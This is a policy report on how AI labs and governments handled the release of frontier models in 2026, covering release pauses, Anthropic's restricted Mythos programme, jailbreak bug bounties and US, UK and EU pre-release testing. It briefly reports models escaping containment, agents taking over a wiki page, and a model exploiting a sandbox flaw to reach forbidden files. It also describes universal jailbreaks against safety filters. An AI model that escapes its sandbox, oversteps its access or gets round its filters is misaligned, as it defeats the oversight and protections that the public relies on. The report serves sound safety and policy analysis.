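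Digital Market Reports wrote that, by early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". Robinson had led the writing of the company's safety reports and so knew how OpenAI turned test results into a public case for release. OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was also worried, though he stayed. In September he wrote that he was "concerned no one is prepared for the consequences" of continued rapid progress and hoped companies would voluntarily slow down until they had common safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Altman shared the essay and called it important. OpenAI was not always as open about its own mistakes. That same week, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that a group of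 OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had failed to disclose it.

On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

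OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Six days later, it announced the pause on general releases.

It is hard to say how common these fears are. "Many" could mean 50 people or 1,000, and contented employees have little reason to call a reporter. People who resign in protest are also most likely to hold strong views. But the Axios report matches what both companies have published. OpenAI had disclosed escapes by its models in July and September, and two weeks before the report, Anthropic had declared that its research threshold was met. Robinson and Pachocki also had better access to the evidence than almost any outsider.

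Anthropic's pause addresses only part of the staff's concern. It keeps new models from the public but not from Anthropic's own staff, so the dangers of internal use remain. Internal use would also keep speeding up Anthropic's research, which could widen the gap between what the company has and what the public has seen. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The pause is good evidence that Anthropic is willing for now, but the company can end it at any time.

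The pause is also a little awkward for the argument behind version 3. If falling behind is so dangerous, it isn't obvious why Anthropic should stop releasing models while its competitors continue. Anthropic could answer that pausing releases would damage its position much less than pausing training, because it can continue its research. It had also stated in April, in version 3.1, that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this was right. But it no longer promises to pause, so the public has to rely on its judgement each time.

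### Limits agreed between companies

Also on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than give up human control. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

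An agreement like this would directly address the collective action problem. In the earlier example, Anthropic's pause made the world less safe only because it raised the risk from other companies by 3 points. If those companies had to stop at the same limit, most of that increase would disappear. The agreement would also help each company's safety team, because executives could no longer answer every objection by pointing to a competitor.

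The companies would first need a way to measure ability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of *N* tokens, where the model gave the correct next token probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formula is

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*), with *n* = *N*.

If a model gives the correct token a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing between four equally likely options. If the probability rises to one in two, perplexity falls to 2, which is a better score. Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it takes little compute to calculate, gives a single number, and tends to improve steadily as developers train larger models on more data.

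Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argued that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection seems the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting the next word of a novel. A company at the perplexity limit could therefore keep building more dangerous models and still comply. It would also put more of its effort into the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August because of safety concerns. A developer could also game the measure without much difficulty, for instance by training a model to predict ordinary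 text slightly worse without weakening its other skills.

A better limit would probably combine perplexity with tests of what a model can do with tools, such as finding new security flaws or carrying out a research project without help. Those tests are slower, and the companies would have to keep agreeing on new ones as models outgrow them. An outside group would also need to run the tests, since each company would have a reason to report a score just under the limit. METR already works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic and could compare the two. The agreement would be much less useful without Google, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers, because a company outside it could exceed the limit while the others waited.

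## Releasing a model only to chosen partners

A safety review can lead to a limited release, in which the developer approves the model for particular users and purposes and keeps it from everyone else. As in an alpha test, a few organisations have a model that the public doesn't, but they use it for their own work rather than to help the developer finish a product. An alpha test normally ends with a launch, whereas a limited release may last for months without the public ever getting that model.

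Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that about 50 organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The company didn't plan to release the model to anyone else.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's staff had spent a few weeks using Mythos Preview to look for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security flaws that a program's developers don't know about. They found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The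 model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance and worked out how to exploit many of them. Few people can do that, and a general release would have given the ability to anyone who could pay for access before software makers had time to fix their products. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary for that reason.

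Anthropic stated in a footnote to the model's system card that its decision to restrict the release did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, the company had assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi supported the restriction but found it alarming that the policy had missed the danger. Version 3 of the policy gave cybersecurity no major place, although Anthropic already knew about the model when it published that version. thezvi argues that safety depends on whether the company can be trusted, because a company with common sense will hold back even if no rule requires it, while rules won't protect people from a company without common sense.

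That seems too pessimistic about rules. OpenAI's framework has a cybersecurity threshold, so when GPT-6 Astra crossed it, outsiders could at least ask what that triggered. Anthropic made the cautious choice here, but no written rule required it, and none determined when the restriction should end.

### Setting the purpose and choosing partners

The first step in a limited release is to decide what the model is for. Anthropic allowed partners to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. Anthropic expected them to search their own code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure devices, and attack their own systems to find weak points. A purpose this narrow is fairly easy to enforce, and much easier than a broad one such as "beneficial research", because a reviewer can usually tell from the logs whether a partner is doing something else.

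Anthropic named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the main criterion was that a successful attack on the partner's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

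Choosing partners by the damage they could prevent is better than choosing the best customers. But Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how well it applied this criterion. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that the Financial Times had identified two of them as NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

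Since 6 October, organisations have been able to apply directly. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, and existing Glasswing members move to the highest.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
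| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main evidence | Proof of identity and a description of the work | Also a record of security testing | Also authority to test such systems, and tasks the lower tier can't cover |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part |

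Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It is less strict about security. Applicants attest to having background checks or company-controlled devices, and the published rules mention no inspection. Inspecting a sample of applicants would be sensible for a tier that allows attacks on power grids.

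### Safeguards, monitoring and the system card

Partners need some safeguards lifted, or the model will refuse the work they joined to do, but the other safeguards can stay. Every tier forbids mass destruction of data, extortion and physical damage, and approval for security work leaves the biology filters in place. Anthropic keeps records of use by default, with exceptions for some customers, so that staff can review suspicious activity. It can narrow or withdraw a partner's access if it sees a violation.

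Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients must apply again for each service, and its clients may receive finished work but may not prompt the model themselves. Without these limits, one approved firm could resell access to hundreds of unvetted ones.

In August Anthropic extended the same idea to its own customers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, a scanning tool that runs the restricted model in the background. A business customer submits its code and gets back a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but can't ask the model to write an attack. This lets many more defenders benefit at lower risk, but a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, so the developer still has to check that customers own the code they scan.

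Vetting the people who use a model doesn't change how the model behaves. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, a later version, Anthropic reported that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. A partner that uses such a model to attack its own systems still has to make sure the model can't reach anyone else's systems.

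The developer should publish a system card even if the public can't use the model, because the public bears some of the risk if a partner misuses the model or a thief gets access to it. Anthropic published a long one for Mythos Preview, its first system card for a model it wasn't selling generally. But by then many partners had been using the model for several weeks. California's SB 53 clearly permits that delay in publishing only if the partners were mainly evaluating the model, rather than already using it to secure their software.

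### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

In April Anthropic said its main condition for releasing models this capable more widely was to first develop safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. On 22 May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough. On 2 June it wrote that it had "yet to develop" them. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and called the new safeguards robust enough.

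Anthropic can't have built the safeguards in seven days, since testers had already spent more than 1,000 hours attacking them. Perhaps the last results arrived that week, or the June statement was out of date when Anthropic published it. Readers can't tell, because Anthropic never announced which test the safeguards had to pass.

When the filters that separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5 detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had deliberately made the filters too broad so that it could launch sooner, and most biology questions went to Opus 4.8.

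There was fairly good evidence that the filters worked. Participants in a bug bounty, who earn rewards for finding weaknesses, made about 100,000 attempts to get past them. SC Media reported that participants found two jailbreaks for specific tasks but no universal jailbreak, which would work on almost any forbidden request. Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. But UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. On 12 June Anthropic disabled both models after a US government order, which Anthropic believed was about another way past the safeguards. It later restored access, starting with some US organisations for Mythos 5.

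| Date in 2026 | General release | Limited release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | None | Mythos Preview, for about 50 organisations, and about 200 from June |
| 9 June | Fable 5, with cybersecurity and biology filters | Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, with cybersecurity filters lifted |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, which also lets anyone look for flaws in source code | Mythos 5.1, for vetted life scientists, and for security teams from October |
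| 9 November | Fable 5.2, with strong filters | Mythos 5.2, for organisations that pass the cybersecurity or life sciences checks |

The September change allowed the public to do much of what Anthropic had restricted in April. Anyone could look for flaws in source code with Fable 5.1, though its filters still blocked many of the steps needed to turn a flaw into an attack. This limit is reasonable because defenders need to find flaws, while attackers also need to exploit them. However, an attacker could get around it by finding a flaw with Fable and writing the exploit some other way.

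Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November versions of Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. The classifiers on Fable, the public version, are separate systems, so someone who stole its weights would have Mythos, the restricted version. Limiting access to Mythos therefore depends on keeping the weights secure.

A developer could make this kind of widening easier to judge by publishing its conditions at the start. In April, for example, Anthropic could have promised a general release once outsiders had spent 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak and UK AISI had finished a full test lasting 20 working days. It could also have set a date by which it would widen access or explain why it hadn't. Fable 5 would have met the first condition but probably not the second, because UK AISI had only a brief testing window.

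### OpenAI's trusted-access programmes

OpenAI adopted a similar approach within weeks of Glasswing. AppSec Santa (2026) dates the change to 30 April, when OpenAI restricted its specialised cyber model to verified defenders under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. It also quotes a TechCrunch headline noting that this came shortly after OpenAI was "dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos". By June, vetted defenders could use a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards to find bugs, study malware and analyse attacks, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Astra's Daybreak Access followed in September.

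OpenAI released the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 to the public and gave approved defenders a less restricted one. In April, Anthropic had withheld its model from the public entirely, even for harmless uses such as writing software or analysing documents. OpenAI's arrangement serves more people, but it requires good enough safeguards on launch day. Anthropic didn't think it had such safeguards in April, so it was right to start with partners. Since Fable 5, the two companies' approaches have been much the same.

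The method also suits biology, where a question about viruses may come from someone developing a gene therapy or someone planning an attack. In June Anthropic announced a programme to give a small number of life science researchers the model with its biology and chemistry filters removed but its cybersecurity filters still on. Opening access is probably riskier in biology than in cybersecurity, because a software maker can send out a patch within days, while a new vaccine takes far longer.

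### How many flaws the partners fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered high or critical in severity, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

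Anthropic gave no total for the flaws the partners had fixed. It does publish figures for its own search for flaws in open-source software. These figures cover all Claude models and exclude what partners found in their own products.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
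| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

In the 164 days between the May and November counts, Anthropic reported 3,491 new flaws and maintainers patched 532, or about 23 a week. The number reported but not known to be patched nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 a week, clearing that backlog would take almost four years even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The May figures for reports and patches come from a copy of Anthropic's dashboard text posted by Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

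That estimate is probably too gloomy. Anthropic may undercount patches, and more than half of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so some aren't real flaws. But the main problem is maintainers' limited capacity. Several told Anthropic in May that they had too little, and some asked it to slow down. By contrast, business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks because they were fixing their own code. Early access helps most when organisations, like Mozilla, can repair what they find. Volunteers would benefit more from extra people to write and check patches than from a stronger model, and the $35 million in credits Anthropic has since offered for open-source security only partly meets that need.

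### Checking the developer's claims

The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but the evidence on that point mostly favours Anthropic. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of UK AISI's simulated multi-step attacks, and Mozilla's results improved sharply, although Mozilla may also have searched harder. thezvi accepted Anthropic's account partly because the claims would have backfired quickly if the large technology firms taking part had found nothing.

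Anthropic has good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, so for each one it publishes only a hash, a string of characters computed from the flaw's description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that the text hasn't changed. A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw was real or serious.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the published entries with Anthropic's totals in September. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed and 247 as withdrawn or duplicates. Of the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information and so has some interest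 in the subject, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

Anthropic's outside reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they examined. This is compatible with Garrity's results because the reviewers count a bug as real even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer doesn't think it needs fixing. Anthropic's claims about severity are weaker. If partners relied on the model's own ratings, the figure of 10,000 serious flaws could be much too high.

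### How long the head start lasted

On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months. About two months later, OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and it confirmed this about a month after that. OpenAI's threshold and Anthropic's "Mythos-class" are different measures, but both describe models that find and exploit unknown flaws with little human help. Counting from April, defenders had roughly four or five months.

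Similar ability also spread through Anthropic's own products. *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes a test in which models try to rediscover known flaws. Mythos 5.1, from September, scored 78.3%, and Opus 5.5, which Anthropic was offering by early October, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. A restriction on one named model therefore quickly becomes obsolete unless the developer applies the same tests and conditions to the next model in its cheaper range.

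A few months was enough time for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws and for about 200 organisations to learn how to work with such a model, but far too little to repair open-source software. On balance, the restriction still seems right, because an immediate general release would have given attackers the model while defenders faced the same backlog.

### Who gains and who is left out

A small group of partners is easier to monitor than the public, but it gives the developer less experience with its safeguards. Working with security teams under contract won't show the developer how criminals try to get around a filter, or how often the filter blocks a student's harmless question. Anthropic therefore planned to try its new safeguards first on a public Opus model, which posed less risk than Mythos Preview. Developers that keep a model restricted for a long time will need another way to test their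 safeguards, such as a bug bounty open to outsiders.

The chosen firms also gain an advantage over their competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the original partners, sell security products, and a rival without the model would struggle to match what they could find with it. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. The AI companies now earn money from a product whose supply they control. A public application process is fairer than lobbying. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such large security projects. That body could also choose the partners, since it would not be selling them anything.

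Everyone else depends on partners to pass on the benefits. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, a small business that installs the update gets the same protection as a bank. But the business gets no help with software written only for its own use. It may even be worse off if it installs updates slowly, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had 200 members in June, at most 0.1% of that number.

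Partners outside the United States also risk losing access by order of the US government. Anthropic's June expansion reached more than 15 countries, but ten days later a US government order barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A foreign power company could meet every condition Anthropic set and still lose the model overnight. It should therefore keep a second tool ready so that its defences don't depend on access that another government can withdraw.

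## Government review before release

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch. The department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to American technology. The government has less formal power before a launch, because no federal law requires a developer to get permission to release a model. Officials who want to test a model before its release have to ask the developer.

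### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

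Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from across government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, which few private evaluators can offer. An official who knows how a secret network is defended can test whether a model could break into it, and doesn't have to tell the developer anything about the network.

CAISI also tests models after release, and NIST doesn't count the two kinds of evaluation separately, so the figure of 40 doesn't show how many took place before release. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing time and no right to delay a launch. NIST expects the work to lead to "voluntary product improvements". In late June, Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* described Meta as the only holdout and reported that the government was urging it to submit its models for testing.

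### What the executive order covers

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had publicly compared an earlier plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. According to Roll Call (2026), the administration considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea. Trump said he didn't want to do anything to hinder the country's lead over China.

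The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified method for measuring how good models are at hacking and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the method to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, let the government test it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early.

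The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead this work. They consult several White House offices and the Commerce Department, through NIST. The order doesn't name CAISI, although CAISI had already done dozens of evaluations. The order covers only hacking, so it wouldn't apply to a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at cyberattacks.

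The government may review a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners", who may receive it well before general release. For example, the government could have the model for 30 days and the partners for another month before the public gets it. There is no minimum, so a developer that gives officials access for a single day has still taken part. A full 30 days would include at least 20 weekdays, which the EU's code of practice treats as normal and outside evaluators have rarely had.

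The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance". Officials therefore can't use the order to require a licence, but it does not limit their other powers. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

On 3 August, a White House official announced that the voluntary tests were final but gave no details of what they measure or who will see the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Companies went to Washington the next day to review the framework. The White House did not plan to publish it, and only companies that might take part would know the details (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House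 framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By then, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the lack of detail (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. But it could publish the review procedure, including how long a review lasts, who reads the results and what happens after a bad result, without helping any attacker. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the public shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" alone. The same objection applies to a government review if its rules aren't public.

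### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 before the framework existed. The White House's science policy office and its Office of the National Cyber Director asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

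Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about the plan on Wednesday 24 June. He said the government had asked for it and that it was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, The Information reported. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" and that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later". The preview opened on Friday to about 20 partners, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon's Bedrock platform was one way for them to reach the model, Quartz (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg.

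In public, OpenAI described the government's role more mildly. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) refers to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also said it shared names and the government gave feedback. In July, a White House official went further and denied that the government had approved anything.

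These accounts can all be roughly true. The government had no licensing power, but it could object to a name, and OpenAI had little reason to risk ignoring an objection. Anthropic had lost two products to a government order two weeks earlier. Altman was probably describing how the process worked in practice, while the White House official was describing the law.

OpenAI said it didn't want this to become the "long-term default". It objected that the process kept its best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the security teams that needed them. It cooperated because it thought this was the surest way to get a wider release within weeks, while it helped the administration design a process companies could reuse.

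CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing a source, reported that the administration had given OpenAI approval by Tuesday 7 July. OpenAI released the model to everyone on Thursday, 13 days after the preview began. The White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

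The public learned very little about what CAISI found. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, from April, has a section on CAISI's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has no such section, and its outside cybersecurity tests come from UK AISI and Irregular, a private firm. CAISI's results may be classified, but OpenAI could still have stated whether CAISI tested the model's abilities, its safeguards or both, and whether the company changed anything as a result.

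### Whether the government was judging the model or the customers

A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with Altman on 24 June and wanted all relevant parts of government to have tested and approved it.

By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-5.6 was less dangerous than the models the company would soon build. OpenAI rated it High in cybersecurity, not Critical, because the largest version, Sol, couldn't complete an attack without help in tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, though it found flaws and some of the pieces of an attack. On one benchmark of exploit writing, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while writing about a third as much text. The government's concern was reasonable, but it intervened at a lower level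 of ability than OpenAI's framework set for the strictest controls.

The most likely explanation for the customer list is that it was a stopgap, limiting who could misuse the model while CAISI finished its tests and OpenAI improved the safeguards. Checking customers' names does not test a model. If officials had mainly feared the customers, general release two weeks later would make little sense, because from 9 July nobody in government was checking who signed up. After the launch, OpenAI kept vetting customers for the most sensitive hacking and biology work through its own trusted-access programmes.

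Such a stopgap is defensible, but the government published no criteria for it. A company that officials turned down couldn't have known whether it had failed a security check or lacked connections in the administration, and it had nowhere to appeal. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime", Roytburg and Nolan reported. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the country had been licensing models informally since Mythos, without consistent rules.

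### Britain's access to American models

UK AISI had better access to GPT-5.6 than most outside evaluators get. OpenAI let it read the model's full chain of thought. To test the safeguards, UK AISI also received the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of the AI monitor that checks answers, and live information on what the filters had detected.

UK AISI's test used a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, equally good models would differ by at least that much about 7% of the time, so this result alone is only suggestive. But Sol also scored higher on expert-level hacking challenges, 95% against 85%. UK AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it to and it already had access. The simulated networks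 were simpler than real ones.

In every round of safeguard testing, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI worked to fix each one before launch and released the model even though UK AISI expected to find more like them. A government body could therefore learn a great deal about a model and help improve it, but could not block its release.

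UK AISI can't count on that access. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI would not get to test them as it usually did. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model twice in a month. Kelly cited a Politico story, whose sources said the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to wait until US authorities had tested the models. Neither company had responded to Kelly's request for confirmation.

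A senior US official told Politico that the developers were American and that the US had followed the same policy for "every new frontier model". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the review of GPT-5.6. UK AISI had finished several rounds of testing by the launch on 9 July, while CAISI's tests and the meetings in Washington had ended only that week, so the two countries' reviews almost certainly overlapped. Perhaps the US had the policy but did not enforce it until September.

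The security case for making UK AISI wait until after launch seems weak. US officials would want to be the first to know if a model found a flaw in an American defence system, but UK AISI has already handled unreleased models with much of their protection removed, and Britain is a close ally. The delay also puts Americans at risk, because UK AISI may not find the next universal jailbreak until criminals already have the model. It could still use the public version, but it would lose the helpful-only version and the ability to see how the filters work, both of which made its earlier work so useful.

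A better arrangement would let the two governments test at the same time and agree in advance which findings UK AISI must keep to itself. The US could still reserve a few classified tests for its own staff.

### What EU authorities can demand

The EU has stronger legal powers than either country, but most of them apply after release. Before a launch, the Commission gets notice that a large model exists and receives a Model Report from companies that follow the code of practice, but it doesn't approve the launch.

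After a model's release, the Commission can use Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act to demand documents and to test the model, either itself or through independent experts. This testing can include access to the source code. The Commission can also require the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. A developer that launches in Europe with weak safeguards risks losing access to that market, but Europeans may have used the model for months by then.

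| Authority | What it can see before release | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, under its agreements | Models that developers submit, often with safeguards removed | Nothing |
| US agencies, under the June order | Models with strong hacking abilities, for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Nothing, but officials can help choose the first partners |
| US Commerce Department, under export controls | Nothing extra | Foreigners' access, which in June led to a complete shutdown |
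| UK AISI | Models that developers choose to share | Nothing |
| European Commission | Notice of large models, and Model Reports | Sales in the EU, normally after release |

### Voluntary testing

Voluntary testing has worked better than critics might have expected. By June nearly every leading American developer was submitting models, and OpenAI delayed a general release on request. Developers tend to share more with a tester they trust than with one who might use the information to block a release. CAISI could adapt its tests quickly because it didn't need a new law for each change.

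However, developers can withdraw from review at any time. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, gives this as one of its main arguments for making review compulsory. Sexton also thinks CAISI's budget of $15 million is far too small for systematic testing, and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year.

A government tester could have far less to spend on testing than a developer does. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips to search GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that comes to about $1 million, or 7% of CAISI's budget, for one kind of test on one family of models. CAISI needs enough people and computing power to notice when a developer's results are wrong, though it doesn't need to repeat all of the developer's testing.

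The GPT-5.6 case also raises doubts about how voluntary the system is. When a government can take a product off the market by other means, its requests carry an implied threat, even if officials don't intend one. Developers then face some of the burdens of regulation without the published rules and right to appeal that normally come with it.

### Mandatory testing without a veto

Congress could require developers to submit every frontier model for review but leave the release decision to them. This would cover developers that don't submit models voluntarily and give officials time to warn power companies or banks about a model that could attack them. The government would not control which products people may use. If the agency had to publish its main findings, a developer that released a model after a bad result would have to explain that decision to customers and, if something went wrong,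 to a court.

Such a law would need a deadline, or a slow agency could block a model by never finishing its review. But a deadline could also let developers launch models before the agency has finished testing them. Suppose an agency has three teams, each team needs 20 working days to test a model, and developers may launch 30 working days after submitting one. If five models arrive at the same time, the teams finish the first three on day 20 and then start on the other two. On day 30, the developers of those two can launch with the tests half done. A developer might deliberately submit a model during a busy month to avoid a full test.

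More staff would reduce this problem. The law could also start the review period only when the agency has working access to the right version of the model, so that a developer couldn't use up the time by sending the wrong checkpoint. The agency could get one extension of ten working days if it gave written reasons. If it still ran out of time, it should have to publish which tests it hadn't finished. These measures would not stop a developer determined to launch a dangerous model.

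### Mandatory approval

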